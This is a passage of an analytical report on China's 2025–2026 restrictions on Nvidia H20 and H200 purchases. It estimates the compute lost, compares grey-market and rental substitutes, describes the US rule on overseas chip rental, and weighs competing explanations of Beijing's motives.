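1,000,000 × 148 ÷ 989.5 ≈ 150,000 H100-equivalents

Memory bandwidth, which usually limits how fast a chip can write answers, gives a figure eight times as high:

1,000,000 × 4.0 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 1.2 million H100s

Which figure is more accurate depends on how many users share each chip. For the same 70-billion-weight model, ignoring the memory that each conversation needs, a million H20s could write as much text as 1.2 million H100s with up to about 37 users per chip. With 100 users per chip they would match about 440,000 H100s, and with several hundred only 150,000. The 150,000 figure also applies to reading prompts. So 1.2 million is the maximum, and a company with a busy chatbot would have lost much less than that.

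The relevant figure for training is 150,000, about 5% of China's estimated computing power. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a pair of articles in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, puts the total at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents. One article added up China's chip supply, and the other worked back from the needs of its AI models. The two estimates were made independently and roughly agreed, but they were meant to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

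The loss looks larger when compared with training capacity alone. ChinaTalk estimated that training China's models required only about 128,000 H100-equivalents of dedicated capacity, so a million H20s could in theory have more than doubled that capacity. In practice, matching one H100 would have required keeping nearly seven H20s supplied with data and power. Firms could also rent far better chips abroad for training. They wanted H20s mainly for serving models, so the loss would have mainly affected that work.

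### The H200s in Hong Kong

The roughly 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong warehouses in early November 2026 had the same arithmetic power as about 600,000 H100s and the memory bandwidth of about 860,000. Four million H20s would be needed to provide as much arithmetic power.

| Chips forgone | Number | In arithmetic (H100 = 1) | In memory bandwidth (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 1,000,000 | 150,000 | 1.2 million |
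| H20, if firms wanted only half | 500,000 | 75,000 | 600,000 |
| H200 | 600,000 | 600,000 | 860,000 |
| H200, if firms wanted only half | 300,000 | 300,000 | 430,000 |

The H200 rows assume that Reuters' two sources were right about the size of the stockpile, that the chips were idle, that Chinese developers would have bought them, and that their mainland data centres had room. The demand assumption is safer for the H200 than for the H20, because firms had ordered more than two million H200s within weeks of Trump's announcement. Some of those orders were surely inflated, and half the stockpile is a sensible low estimate.

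Huawei could not have filled the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that DeepSeek researchers found the Ascend 910C performed 60% as well as an H100. At that rate, replacing 600,000 H200s would take a million 910Cs, more than all the Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025.

The H200 loss is so far a delay, whereas the H20 sales never happened. Very few H200s had reached the mainland or Hong Kong by mid-July. If the 600,000 arrived at an even pace from then until early November, the average chip had waited just under three months by early December. That is equivalent to leaving about 140,000 H100s switched off for a year. With a more willing Beijing, Nvidia might have delivered chips in the spring, in which case the loss is larger.

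Delays hurt developers because chips become outdated. In its 2025 report, the Institute for Progress found that developers had used each recent generation of chips to train leading models for about four years. The H200 came out in March 2024, so one that stayed in a warehouse until the end of 2027 would have little of that time left. The institute had also calculated that Chinese laboratories could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as American ones at about 50% higher cost. It assumed that Beijing would not restrict a chip for which China had no competitor, but Chinese customs blocked the H200 about five weeks later.

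Adding the H20 and H200 losses together would overstate the total loss. A company with plenty of H20s for its users would have wanted fewer H200s, and it could not have spent the same money on both.

### Stockpiles, rented chips and the grey market

Firms had three main substitutes besides Chinese chips, starting with the Nvidia hardware they already owned. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in early 2025, or about 370,000 chips, in addition to those sold in 2024. Firms had already paid for these chips, so using them was a cheap way to limit the campaign's effects for a while. But a stockpile does not grow as firms add users, and the H800s that Chinese firms bought for training in 2023 are nearing the end of their four-year service life.

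Rented chips made up for more of the loss, especially in training. Chinese companies could not import Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but until November 2026 they could legally use them in data centres in Malaysia or Japan. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia this way, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell chip more than twice as fast as the H100. Many Chinese customers of the region's data centres signed contracts for five to seven years.

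Estimates of how much computing power Chinese firms could use abroad vary widely. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a May 2026 blog post, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is what could be left after American laboratories take their share of rented chips, and the lower one is more likely, according to the post. The Institute for Progress projected about one million by the end of 2026 and nearly three times that a year later. If one million is right, the H200s in Hong Kong had 60% as much computing power as everything Chinese firms could use abroad, or 30% if firms wanted only half of those H200s.

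Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research told Kok and colleagues that overseas data centres supplied roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. The share depends on how much they had at home, which is also uncertain. If they had a million H100-equivalents abroad and 2.8 million at home, the share would be 26%. According to an estimate in the May blog post, a million would add at least 80% to China's computing power, which implies at most 1.25 million at home and an overseas share of at least 44%.

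The grey market was the last resort for companies that could not get official approval. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the end of October 2026, sellers were asking 6 million yuan or more for an eight-chip H200 server, according to AsiaOne. That is about $110,000 per chip, up from some $37,000 a year earlier.

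The table converts the prices into dollars per H100 of performance. It uses the B200's published speeds, which are about 2.3 times the H100's for arithmetic and 2.4 times for memory bandwidth.

| Way of getting chips | Price per chip | Per H100 of arithmetic | Per H100 of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20, bought legally in 2025 | $12,300 | $82,000 | $10,300 |
| H200, bought legally in 2026 | $27,000 | $27,000 | $19,000 |
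| B200, rented by Tencent in Japan | $80,000 | $35,000 | $33,000 |
| H200, grey market, October 2026 | $110,000 | $110,000 | $77,000 |

The comparison is rough, because a grey-market price includes the server, while rent also covers power and the building but leaves the customer with nothing when the contract ends. Even so, the differences are large enough to matter. The H20 was expensive for its arithmetic throughput, so a company that had to rent B200s for training was hardly worse off. For serving users, the H20 cost about a third as much as a rented B200. China's rules on sending personal data abroad also make it awkward to process domestic users' conversations in Malaysia. Firms could therefore replace the H20 fairly easily for training, but not for serving users, which it did best.

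### The US rule on rented computing

American officials had been moving against overseas chip rental for some months. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a US agency was mapping how Chinese firms legally rented chips abroad, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. Nvidia then told foreign cloud providers that at least 51% of their revenue had to come from outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026).

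On 16 November 2026 the US government filed a rule that directly restricted overseas rental, and it took effect three days later. The Commerce Department's export-licensing arm, BIS (2026), said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips to China. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, explains the mechanism. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters in China, or to any subsidiary of one. "Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million:

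12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Tencent's 15,000 B200s far exceed the limit. An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among several buildings, because the rule counts data centres together if they share computing work over a network. The rule also applies if an operator buys chips for someone else and later rents them to a Chinese firm. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Separately, the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

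Lenders and suppliers reacted before the 90 days were up. Kok and colleagues reported that bankers had paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre meant for ByteDance. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia.

The rule made Beijing's earlier refusal costlier because it took away the best replacement, renting chips abroad. Before the rule, a company without H200s could rent the same training power for about $35,000 per H100, only $8,000 more than the price of the H200 it had missed. Matching all 600,000 H200s this way would have cost about $21 billion. At grey-market prices it would cost $66 billion, and smugglers could not have supplied nearly that many. H200s already installed in China would have kept running whatever the US decided about Malaysia.

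The H20s that Chinese firms passed up in 2025 would be more useful now to a company that loses its rented chips. That company has to move training back to China, onto machines it also needs to serve users. H20s could have served those users and freed better chips for training.

How much more the refusal hurts Chinese developers depends on how strictly Washington enforces the rule. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. If Washington enforces its limits on rental and smuggling and also withdraws the H200 licences, Rhodium expects the American lead in 2027 to be twelvefold instead of sixfold. By 2030 the lead could be between fivefold and seventeenfold, depending on how many chips Chinese factories make. In Rhodium's other scenario, Trump lets Chinese firms keep renting computing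 power through American cloud companies, and the lead shrinks. Rhodium considers a muddled policy between the two most likely.

Beijing did not cause the loss of rented capacity, and officials in the autumn of 2025 could not have known when it would come. But they had seen Washington cut off the H20 without notice that April. The risk of another sudden cutoff, which made them wary of buying Nvidia's chips, applied even more to chips rented abroad.

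### What developers have said

Tencent and Alibaba complained openly about the American rule. "It sets everyone back in China," Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on an earnings call on 18 November. He told investors that everyone would have less advanced computing power, however early they had begun leasing abroad, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). He expected delays in training the next versions of Tencent's models. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the next day that the company might scale back its long-term target for expanding data centres.

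Neither executive appears to have criticised Beijing's limits in public. When Reuters asked about the H200s in Hong Kong, Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent did not respond. Complaints about the Chinese restrictions have come from anonymous sources, such as one who told the Financial Times that companies were struggling to use their chips in Hong Kong. Firms that need regulators' goodwill would be expected to stay quiet, so little can be inferred from their silence about how much the restrictions hurt.

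American advocates of export controls have also cited Chinese executives' remarks. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026, David Feith argued that the controls work, saying that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had publicly described limited access to advanced chips as the main constraint on their ambitions. A chip shortage would hurt a developer in the same way whichever government caused it, so these remarks don't show how much of the harm came from American controls and how much from Beijing's campaign.

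Beijing's own change of policy suggests that the restrictions were harming Chinese developers. In July, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) called this a compromise to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck". Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who specialises in export controls, thought domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon.

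By November, DeepSeek's problem was chip supply. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that buyers like DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips, while SMIC was running at 98% of capacity. He thought Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu would cope best because they had invested early in their own data centres. Start-ups such as MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, were the most exposed because they would have to rent from their rivals.

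Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the start-ups' shortage of computing power to both American controls and a lack of capital. Even Alibaba, which planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, was spending far less than Microsoft, which spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. A small laboratory might not have been able to afford many H200s even if Beijing had let them all in. It could still have benefited indirectly, because larger firms with more chips would have had more computing power to rent out.

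### Strong models despite the shortage

Chinese developers still produced very good models in 2026, which suggests that the campaign did not cripple them. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November, the writer Dan Wang put the leading American laboratories six to nine months ahead, although the United States had about seven times as much computing power. The news agency AFP, in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), described Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot as steadily closing the gap with their American rivals.

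Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that scarcity probably encouraged Chinese developers to do more with fewer chips. Its examples include DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which compresses the data a model stores in memory for each conversation, so that one chip can serve more users. But DeepSeek published the method in 2024, before Beijing's campaign, when American export controls had already made chips scarce.

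Chinese developers' progress has other possible explanations that are more consistent with the campaign having set them back. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the output of American ones, although analysts told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, that this was not the only reason for their progress. Some of the best Chinese models were also built using rented Nvidia chips, so their quality partly reflects how well renting worked as a substitute for buying. The November rule has put that substitute in doubt.

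The quality of Chinese models is also a poor measure of the effect of losing the H20, because a company short of inference chips can still train an excellent model. Its customers would later face slower answers, higher prices or usage limits. Here too, the evidence suggests slower growth rather than a crisis. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53% in the year to the July–September quarter of 2026, and ABC News quoted a consultant who saw a lot of "untapped demand" among Chinese businesses.

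### Protection from an American cutoff

The restrictions may also have helped Chinese developers, because a developer that has learned to use Chinese chips will suffer less if Washington suddenly stops Nvidia's sales, as it did in April 2025. Tan Kong Yam, an economist in Singapore, told Kok and colleagues that China's main lesson was that it could not depend on "the goodwill of individual American corporate leaders".

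The risk of a cutoff is a good reason to learn to use Huawei's chips, but a weaker reason to refuse Nvidia's. A cutoff stops future deliveries, but chips a company already owns keep working unless Washington finds a way to disable them. A firm that bought H20s in September 2025 would still have had them in November 2026. If hardware is the only concern, the best protection against a cutoff is to buy as much as possible beforehand, as Chinese firms did in early 2025.

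The protection has to come from better domestic chips and software. Huawei was already selling every chip it could make, so refusing the H20 probably helped software more than chip output. Beijing's July 2026 policy of allowing some H200s for training offered much of that benefit with less harm to AI developers. But officials then let in only a small share of the H200s that companies could have bought.

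## Competing explanations of Beijing's motive

Chinese officials have never published their reasons for steering companies away from Nvidia's chips. The CAC's security charge comes closest, but the regulator did not link it to purchases. Analysts, American officials and advisers to the Chinese government have offered four explanations: Beijing was bargaining for better chips or wider relief from US export controls; it was building its own chip industry; it feared foreign control over its hardware; or its leaders were angry about a remark by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary.

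In *Trump wants China "addicted" to Nvidia chips. Beijing has other ideas*, Miller wrote in August 2025 that Trump's decision to allow the H20 looked like a straightforward win for China, yet Beijing hesitated and had its regulators investigate the chip. All four explanations can account for that response, but they imply different reactions to Trump's offer of the much stronger H200 in December 2025.

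### Bargaining for better chips

When the CAC ordered firms to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D in September 2025, several Western analysts suspected a negotiating tactic. In Newsio's *Cold shoulder* (2025), a reposted CNBC article, AJ Kourabi of SemiAnalysis called the order a likely tactic in talks that also covered tariffs. Reva Goujon of Rhodium Group thought Beijing might be rejecting Nvidia's weaker chips to negotiate for stronger ones. An opinion article in UnHerd stated more firmly that the ban was meant to gain bargaining power, not to break completely with American technology. According to a summary in Fudzilla, advisers to Chinese officials told the Wall Street Journal that Beijing wanted to show it still had leverage over Nvidia.

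The argument has four steps:

1. Washington and Nvidia wanted the sales, so a refusal would hurt them.
2. Beijing could reverse its refusal at any time.
3. Washington would respond to the refusal with a better offer.
4. Beijing would then accept.

Washington and Nvidia clearly wanted the sales. Jensen Huang valued the Chinese market at $50 billion. According to Fortune (2025), American officials seemed to have decided that it was better for Nvidia to keep selling there. Once H200 sales became legal, the head of the export-licensing bureau pressed his staff to approve them faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

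The US government had little money at stake. Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter ending in October 2025, which would have made the government's 15% share $300 million to $750 million. Washington cared more about keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology. A bargain would therefore have been awkward for Beijing, because its main offer would have been to continue that dependence, which it said it wanted to end.

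Reversing the refusal would have been easy, since officials had never published a ban.

There is some evidence that refusing brought better offers. On 11 August 2025, less than two weeks after the CAC summoned Nvidia, Trump hinted that he would approve a scaled-back Blackwell chip for China, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2025). Four months later he offered the H200. But Beijing's control of rare earths, the metals used in magnets for cars and weapons, gave it much stronger leverage. In ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, an exchange among China specialists in late September 2025, several contributors said rare earths gave Beijing the upper hand.

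One of them thought pressure on Nvidia was useful in a different way, as leverage over Huang, who seemed to have a lot of influence with Trump. A commentary in NUS BizBeat, from the National University of Singapore, likewise argued that Beijing had learned to use American corporate lobbying to win concessions. Huang did lobby for the H200, but he had strong reasons to do so without Chinese encouragement.

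It was also unclear whether a better chip would count as an American concession. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in October 2025, Domino Theory wrote that it could not tell which side would be pressing the other over the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia was reportedly planning for China. If Washington was already eager to sell the chip, Beijing did not need to give up H20s to get it.

### The trade talks of July to October 2025

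The table shows the campaign alongside the trade negotiations. Several dates in the right-hand column are when news reports appeared, often days or weeks after officials had acted.

| Date (2025) | Trade negotiations | Measures affecting Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-July | Lutnick makes his "addicted" remark | Nvidia says H20 sales can resume |
| 31 July | – | The CAC summons Nvidia |
| 10–12 August | News of a Chinese request on memory chips; Trump extends the tariff truce | News of official notices against the H20 |
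| Late August | – | News that officials have told firms to stop buying |
| 15 September | Negotiators announce a framework deal on TikTok | China's market regulator publishes its antitrust finding |
| 17 September | – | News of the order against the RTX Pro 6000D |
| 19 September | Trump and Xi speak by phone | – |
| 25 September | Trump approves the TikTok deal; China puts six US companies on its sanctions lists | – |
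| 10 October | – | News of the customs inspections |
| Late October | China delays new rare-earth controls; Trump and Xi meet | The chip restrictions stay |
| Early November | – | News that state-funded data centres must use Chinese AI chips |

The sequence of events looks suggestive, especially in mid-September. Goujon doubted it was a coincidence, because China had also just opened an investigation into imports of American analog chips, which are simpler chips that handle signals such as sound and voltage.

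But timing alone proves little, because there were so many US-China events in this period. Of the 108 days from 15 July to 30 October, 48 fall within a week of the truce extension, the TikTok framework, the phone call, Trump's TikTok order or the presidents' meeting on 30 October. Officials who ignored the talks would therefore still have had a 44% chance of acting within a week of one of these events. Counting other meetings between the two sides would raise that figure.

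Nvidia's schedule also explains some of the dates. Officials could hardly discourage purchases of the RTX Pro 6000D before companies had started testing it. Beijing had also been steering firms away from the H20 since at least September 2024, before Trump returned to office and started the trade war.

Chinese negotiators' requests are better evidence of Beijing's motive. Dawn's *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal* (2025), a Reuters summary of a Financial Times report, said that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington they wanted looser controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal before a possible Trump–Xi summit. According to Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025), China argued that the controls held back its companies' efforts to make their own AI chips. One insider called relaxing them "a gift to Huawei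 and SMIC".

In Madrid in September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng asked the United States to end both tariffs and export controls, according to Fudzilla's summary. The American side refused and said there would be no summit without a deal on TikTok. ChannelNews' *Nvidia's Compliant Chip Blacklisted in Technology Sovereignty Push* reported that Beijing kept pressing for access to advanced AI and semiconductor technology.

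These requests show that Beijing was bargaining over export controls, but not that it refused the H20 as part of the bargain. No published account appears to describe a Chinese negotiator offering to let firms buy H20s in return for memory or anything else. China's commerce ministry denied that Washington had released the H20 at China's request, according to Geopolitechs. That denial was useful in negotiations because Beijing would owe nothing for a concession it had not requested.

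The request for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory is also odd if Beijing mainly wanted better Nvidia chips. Supply of this memory was the main limit on Huawei's output, so looser controls would have helped China make chips that compete with Nvidia's.

On 29 October, Trump said he would raise Nvidia's Blackwell chips with Xi the next day, according to TechCentral's *Nvidia takes centre stage in US-China trade chess match* (2025). Tom's Hardware reported that China put off its new rare-earth controls but kept its restrictions on Nvidia's chips. The news about state-funded data centres came days later. So Beijing eased one form of pressure as relations improved and apparently tightened the other. That suggests it did not see the chip restrictions mainly as something to trade away, although it may have been keeping them for a later round.

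### Building a domestic chip industry

According to the industrial explanation, Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy and improve Chinese chips, and accepted that its AI developers would have less computing power for some years. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) sets out this case in the most detail and compares it to China's treatment of payment cards. In the early 2000s, officials kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments even though the local company, China UnionPay, had a worse network. Shops and customers put up with worse service while UnionPay caught up. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but Mastercard got its licence only in 2020 and processed its first domestic payment in 2024. Visa was still waiting in 2026.

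The comparison with UnionPay shows that Chinese officials are willing to accept worse service for a long time. It is a weaker guide to whether the policy will work for chips, because UnionPay did not depend on scarce foreign parts, whereas Huawei could not get enough memory. Delay also does more harm in AI, where a chip is useful for training leading models for only about four years.

The China technology analyst Paul Triolo, whom Brookings quotes, argued that large H200 purchases would slow the adoption of domestic chips and give companies less reason to adapt their software to those chips. This is the most convincing version of the industrial case. Huawei was already selling every chip it could make, so Nvidia was not taking sales from it in the short run. But companies that bought Nvidia's chips could still end up spending less of the engineering time that Huawei's software needed.

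Beijing's confidence mattered as well as its ambition. Qingyuan Lin, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told CNBC that China was much more confident in its domestic chip sector than it used to be. Stratfor said in *China's Chip Advances Increase Beijing's Leverage in Talks With the U.S* (2025) that this confidence allowed Beijing to act more aggressively towards Western technology companies. Ray Wang of the research firm Futurum Group, however, called it misleading to suggest that China could keep advancing at its current pace on domestic chips alone.

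Premier Li Qiang had said that a lack of Nvidia chips was limiting China's AI development, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. His statement makes it harder to argue that officials kept out the H20 because they thought nobody needed it.

### Fear of foreign control

The worry that Washington could track or disable chips running in China is often confused with the separate worry that it could block further sales.

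The CAC summoned Nvidia over possible tracking and shutdown functions in its chips ten days after the Ministry of State Security warned about foreign backdoors. Geopolitechs took the concern seriously at the time and argued that American plans for location checks on exported chips had prompted the CAC to act. Nobody had shown that the H20 contained such functions, but the fear that future American rules would require them had some technical basis.

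Brookings emphasises the other worry, arguing that Chinese regulators no longer see American chip companies as reliable suppliers. Washington had allowed the H20, banned it and allowed it again within four months. If Chinese developers learned to depend on the H200, Washington could ban that chip too.

Fear of a sales cutoff overlaps a great deal with the industrial explanation, since both would give Beijing a reason to want better Chinese chips. But a government that only feared a cutoff would welcome any reliable supplier, Chinese or foreign, and would have good reason to stockpile Nvidia's chips while it could. A government that wanted to build its own chip industry might keep Nvidia's chips out even if it fully trusted Washington to keep allowing sales.

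### Lutnick's remark

On 15 July 2025, just after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, Lutnick explained the decision on CNBC. He said the United States wanted to sell China enough chips that "their developers get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*, Bloomberg). He added that China would not get America's best, second-best or third-best products: "I think fourth best is where we've come out."

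In China, Lutnick's word "addicted" recalls the opium that British merchants sold there in the nineteenth century, a trade that led to two wars. Geopolitechs reported at the end of July that scepticism about the H20 had risen sharply in China after Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as an inferior chip that could slow Huawei's growth. The Financial Times later reported that Lutnick's remark had angered senior Chinese officials. According to one summary of that report, the CAC told firms within a week of the remark to stop ordering the H20.

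The guidance against the H20 began ten months before Lutnick spoke, so anger at his remarks is a poor explanation for the whole campaign, though it may help explain why officials acted that July.

Lutnick's remarks also gave Chinese officials a reason, apart from any insult, to avoid the chips, since the seller openly hoped to make them dependent on its product. The December offer helps to separate the effect of the insult from that of the strategy. Trump's administration again hoped to hold back Huawei by selling American chips in China, but this time it offered a much better product and did not repeat the line about addiction. Beijing still resisted, so the American strategy probably mattered to it more than Lutnick's choice of words.

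### Which explanations can hold together

Most of the explanations are compatible. Beijing could want its own chip industry, fear American control over its hardware, and bargain with Washington at the same time. Lutnick's remark gave it a reason to act on the first two motives. Kourabi thought China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips "while also getting the best possible chip in the meantime". Analysts quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *China's US Chip Probes, Curbs Seen as More Than Just Trade Negotiation* (2025) warned Washington not to assume that the September order was only a bargaining tactic.

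If Beijing would have restricted Nvidia's chips anyway, it loses nothing by also presenting the restriction as leverage. Domestic chipmakers still benefit if Washington makes no better offer.

The bargaining and protection explanations conflict over better chips. If Beijing was only bargaining, it refused chips to get better ones, but if it wanted only to protect domestic companies, better chips should worry it more because they are harder for those companies to match. Its response to the H20 could not reveal which motive was stronger, since both led to a refusal.

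### What happened when the H200 arrived

| Explanation | Expected response to the H200 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining for better chips | Accept it, perhaps after a short delay | Customs blocked it in January 2026; officials let in small numbers from the summer |
| Domestic chip industry | Refuse it, or admit it only where Chinese chips fall short | Officials offered small quotas for training and reserved inference for Chinese chips |
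| Fear of tracking or shutdown | Refuse it and remove similar chips already in use | Officials admitted some H200s and left most installed Nvidia chips alone |
| Fear of a sales cutoff | Avoid depending on it | Officials kept purchases small |
| Anger at Lutnick | Relax as the insult faded | Restrictions lasted well over a year |

**Bargaining.** The bargaining argument predicted a much better offer, and the H200 was one, yet Beijing blocked it within about five weeks. The quotas Beijing promised AI companies in July 2026 covered only a fraction of the chips waiting in Hong Kong by November. AsiaOne describes the H200 licences as part of an arrangement that Washington and Beijing negotiated. If that is accurate, Beijing turned down a concession it had helped negotiate.

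Supporters of the bargaining explanation can reply that Beijing was holding out for more. Washington had gone from allowing the H20 to allowing the H200 in five months, so Beijing might have expected Blackwell chips or chipmaking equipment next. Trump himself had raised hopes of a Blackwell sale. The reply is reasonable, and Washington still barred Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell data-centre chip, in October 2026.

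The Trump–Xi summit in Beijing in May 2026 gave China a good opportunity to ask for concessions, but Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said afterwards that the two sides had not discussed the chip controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026). The consultancy Trivium China (2026) concluded that easing the American controls was no longer one of Beijing's top priorities. In its view, the controls even helped Beijing by forcing Chinese companies to work with Chinese chips. Congress was not moving towards a better offer on equipment either. The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing* described a House bill that would tighten the equipment rules.

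Greer may have played down the subject, and lower-level officials may have discussed it elsewhere. But the reply has a more basic weakness: its supporters could explain any refusal by saying that Beijing wanted an even better chip. To make it testable, they would have to name the offer that Beijing would accept. The easing in July also came without an obvious American concession, when Chinese companies were running short of computing power.

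A more modest bargaining goal, avoiding much stricter controls, is more plausible. Trivium thought Beijing would tolerate the existing controls as long as Washington did not suddenly tighten them sharply. One ChinaFile contributor recalled Bessent saying after the Madrid talks that China had got "the promise of things that won't happen". But refusing Nvidia's chips would have given Beijing less leverage to secure such a promise than threatening to cut off rare earths.

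**Security.** Fear of a backdoor cannot have been the main reason for the campaign unless officials thought the risk acceptable outside sensitive work. If they had believed that Washington could shut down Nvidia's chips at will, the most urgent danger would have been the hundreds of thousands already running in China. Officials told some state-funded data centres to remove foreign chips, but they do not appear to have told private companies to unplug the H20s they were using. They then allowed in Nvidia's H200s, which run firmware that only Nvidia can sign.

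Beijing may have considered American chips a greater security risk for inference than for training. If Washington disabled a training cluster, a company would lose weeks of work, but if it disabled the chips serving users, the service would stop at once. Allowing H200s for training and preferring Chinese chips for inference therefore makes some sense as a security policy. But it makes just as much sense as an industrial policy, because Chinese chips are best at inference.

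The chips' destination is slightly more informative about Beijing's motive. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of them were kept outside the mainland. This kept foreign hardware off mainland networks, but the reported reason was to support domestic chipmakers.

**Industry.** Beijing loosened the rules in July 2026 as demand soared, which it would have had no reason to do if it cared only about its chipmakers. A Bloomberg article carried by The Straits Times reported that officials had held up the H200 partly because they feared a flood of American chips would hinder the domestic industry, and that the rising demand helped to change their minds. Analysts quoted by Feng called the result a "middle-ground solution" that gave Chinese chipmakers more time. Companies had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs.

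The industrial explanation still holds if officials were weighing the chip industry against the AI industry and gave AI more weight once the shortage became serious. This theory is more flexible than simple protection, and a little too flexible, since it can explain both tightening and loosening. It does make one definite prediction, that officials would loosen first where Chinese chips are weakest, and they did so by starting with training.

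The RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card, is harder to explain by any of these motives, because Beijing seemed more willing to allow it than the more powerful H200. If Beijing were holding out for a better chip, it would be unlikely to accept a worse one. If it feared Nvidia's firmware, it would have no reason to prefer this card. If it wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, it should worry about a card that could do the inference work reserved for their chips. Perhaps officials minded it less because Nvidia designed it for professional computers rather than the large clusters that train leading models. The shortage must also have contributed, given the size of the orders that Reuters reported.

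### Disagreement among agencies and companies

Some of Beijing's policy shifts may not reflect a single motive. The CAC, the NDRC, MIIT and the commerce ministry, which deals with Washington, could each have supported restrictions for its own reasons and wanted different exceptions. In January 2026 the government reportedly approved large H200 purchases two weeks after customs had blocked the chip, and almost no chips arrived for months. Such inconsistency would be less likely if officials had agreed on their aims.

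The companies had their own reasons to keep buying from Nvidia. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent compete with Huawei in cloud computing, AI models and consumer services, and Brookings points out that they would rather not depend on a rival for their chips. They also needed chips to serve their users. Chinese firms ordered H200s early in 2026 and later told Nvidia they could not complete the orders, according to Tom's Hardware. If they then lobbied for exceptions, the quotas of July 2026 may have been a compromise between officials and companies, unrelated to Washington.

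There is little direct evidence of a dispute, however. None of the agencies has criticised another in public, and the published reports rarely say who argued for what. The repeated policy changes in January may also have happened because the government was still deciding what its policy would be. Quartz, citing The Information, reported that officials asked firms to pause their orders to prevent a last-minute buying spree while the government decided on the conditions for access.

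### How American officials and analysts read the refusal

American officials mostly settled on the industrial explanation. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said on 12 December 2025 that China had figured out the American strategy and was rejecting the H200 in favour of its own chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Sacks was relying on news reports, and TTNews' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval* noted that Beijing had not yet publicly accepted or rejected the chip. His statement correctly predicted what customs would do a month later, but it added no independent evidence about Beijing's motive.

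In April 2026 Lutnick said that Beijing was blocking imports to steer investment towards Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. After the May summit, Trump said that China had not bought the H200 "because they chose not to. They want to try and develop their own." He also said that the chip had come up in his talks with Xi and that "something could happen". Greer said that they had not discussed export controls, but the two accounts may be compatible, because Washington had already licensed the chips and the remaining decision was China's. Greer called it a "sovereign decision", according to World Trade Scanner's *China Holds Back Nvidia AI Chip Purchases Despite Trump-Xi Summit* (2026).

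These officials probably had better information than outside analysts, but they also had a policy to defend. Critics in Congress had attacked the H200 decision as a gift to China. If China was refusing the chips to become self-reliant, the officials could more easily argue that American chips would have held Huawei back.

Beijing's public statements are too general to establish its motive. When reporters asked about the H200 in July 2026, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said China opposed the "weaponisation" of technological and economic issues. That could refer to export controls, kill switches or both.

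Outside analysts moved in the same direction as the American officials. Many had talked about leverage in September 2025, but by mid-2026 Brookings and Trivium both stressed self-reliance. Brookings overstated the case when it wrote that Beijing would not let Chinese companies use American chips for their models even if they wanted to. Within weeks, officials promised some of those companies H200s for training, and Nvidia's sales rose in the following months.

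### Evidence that would separate the explanations

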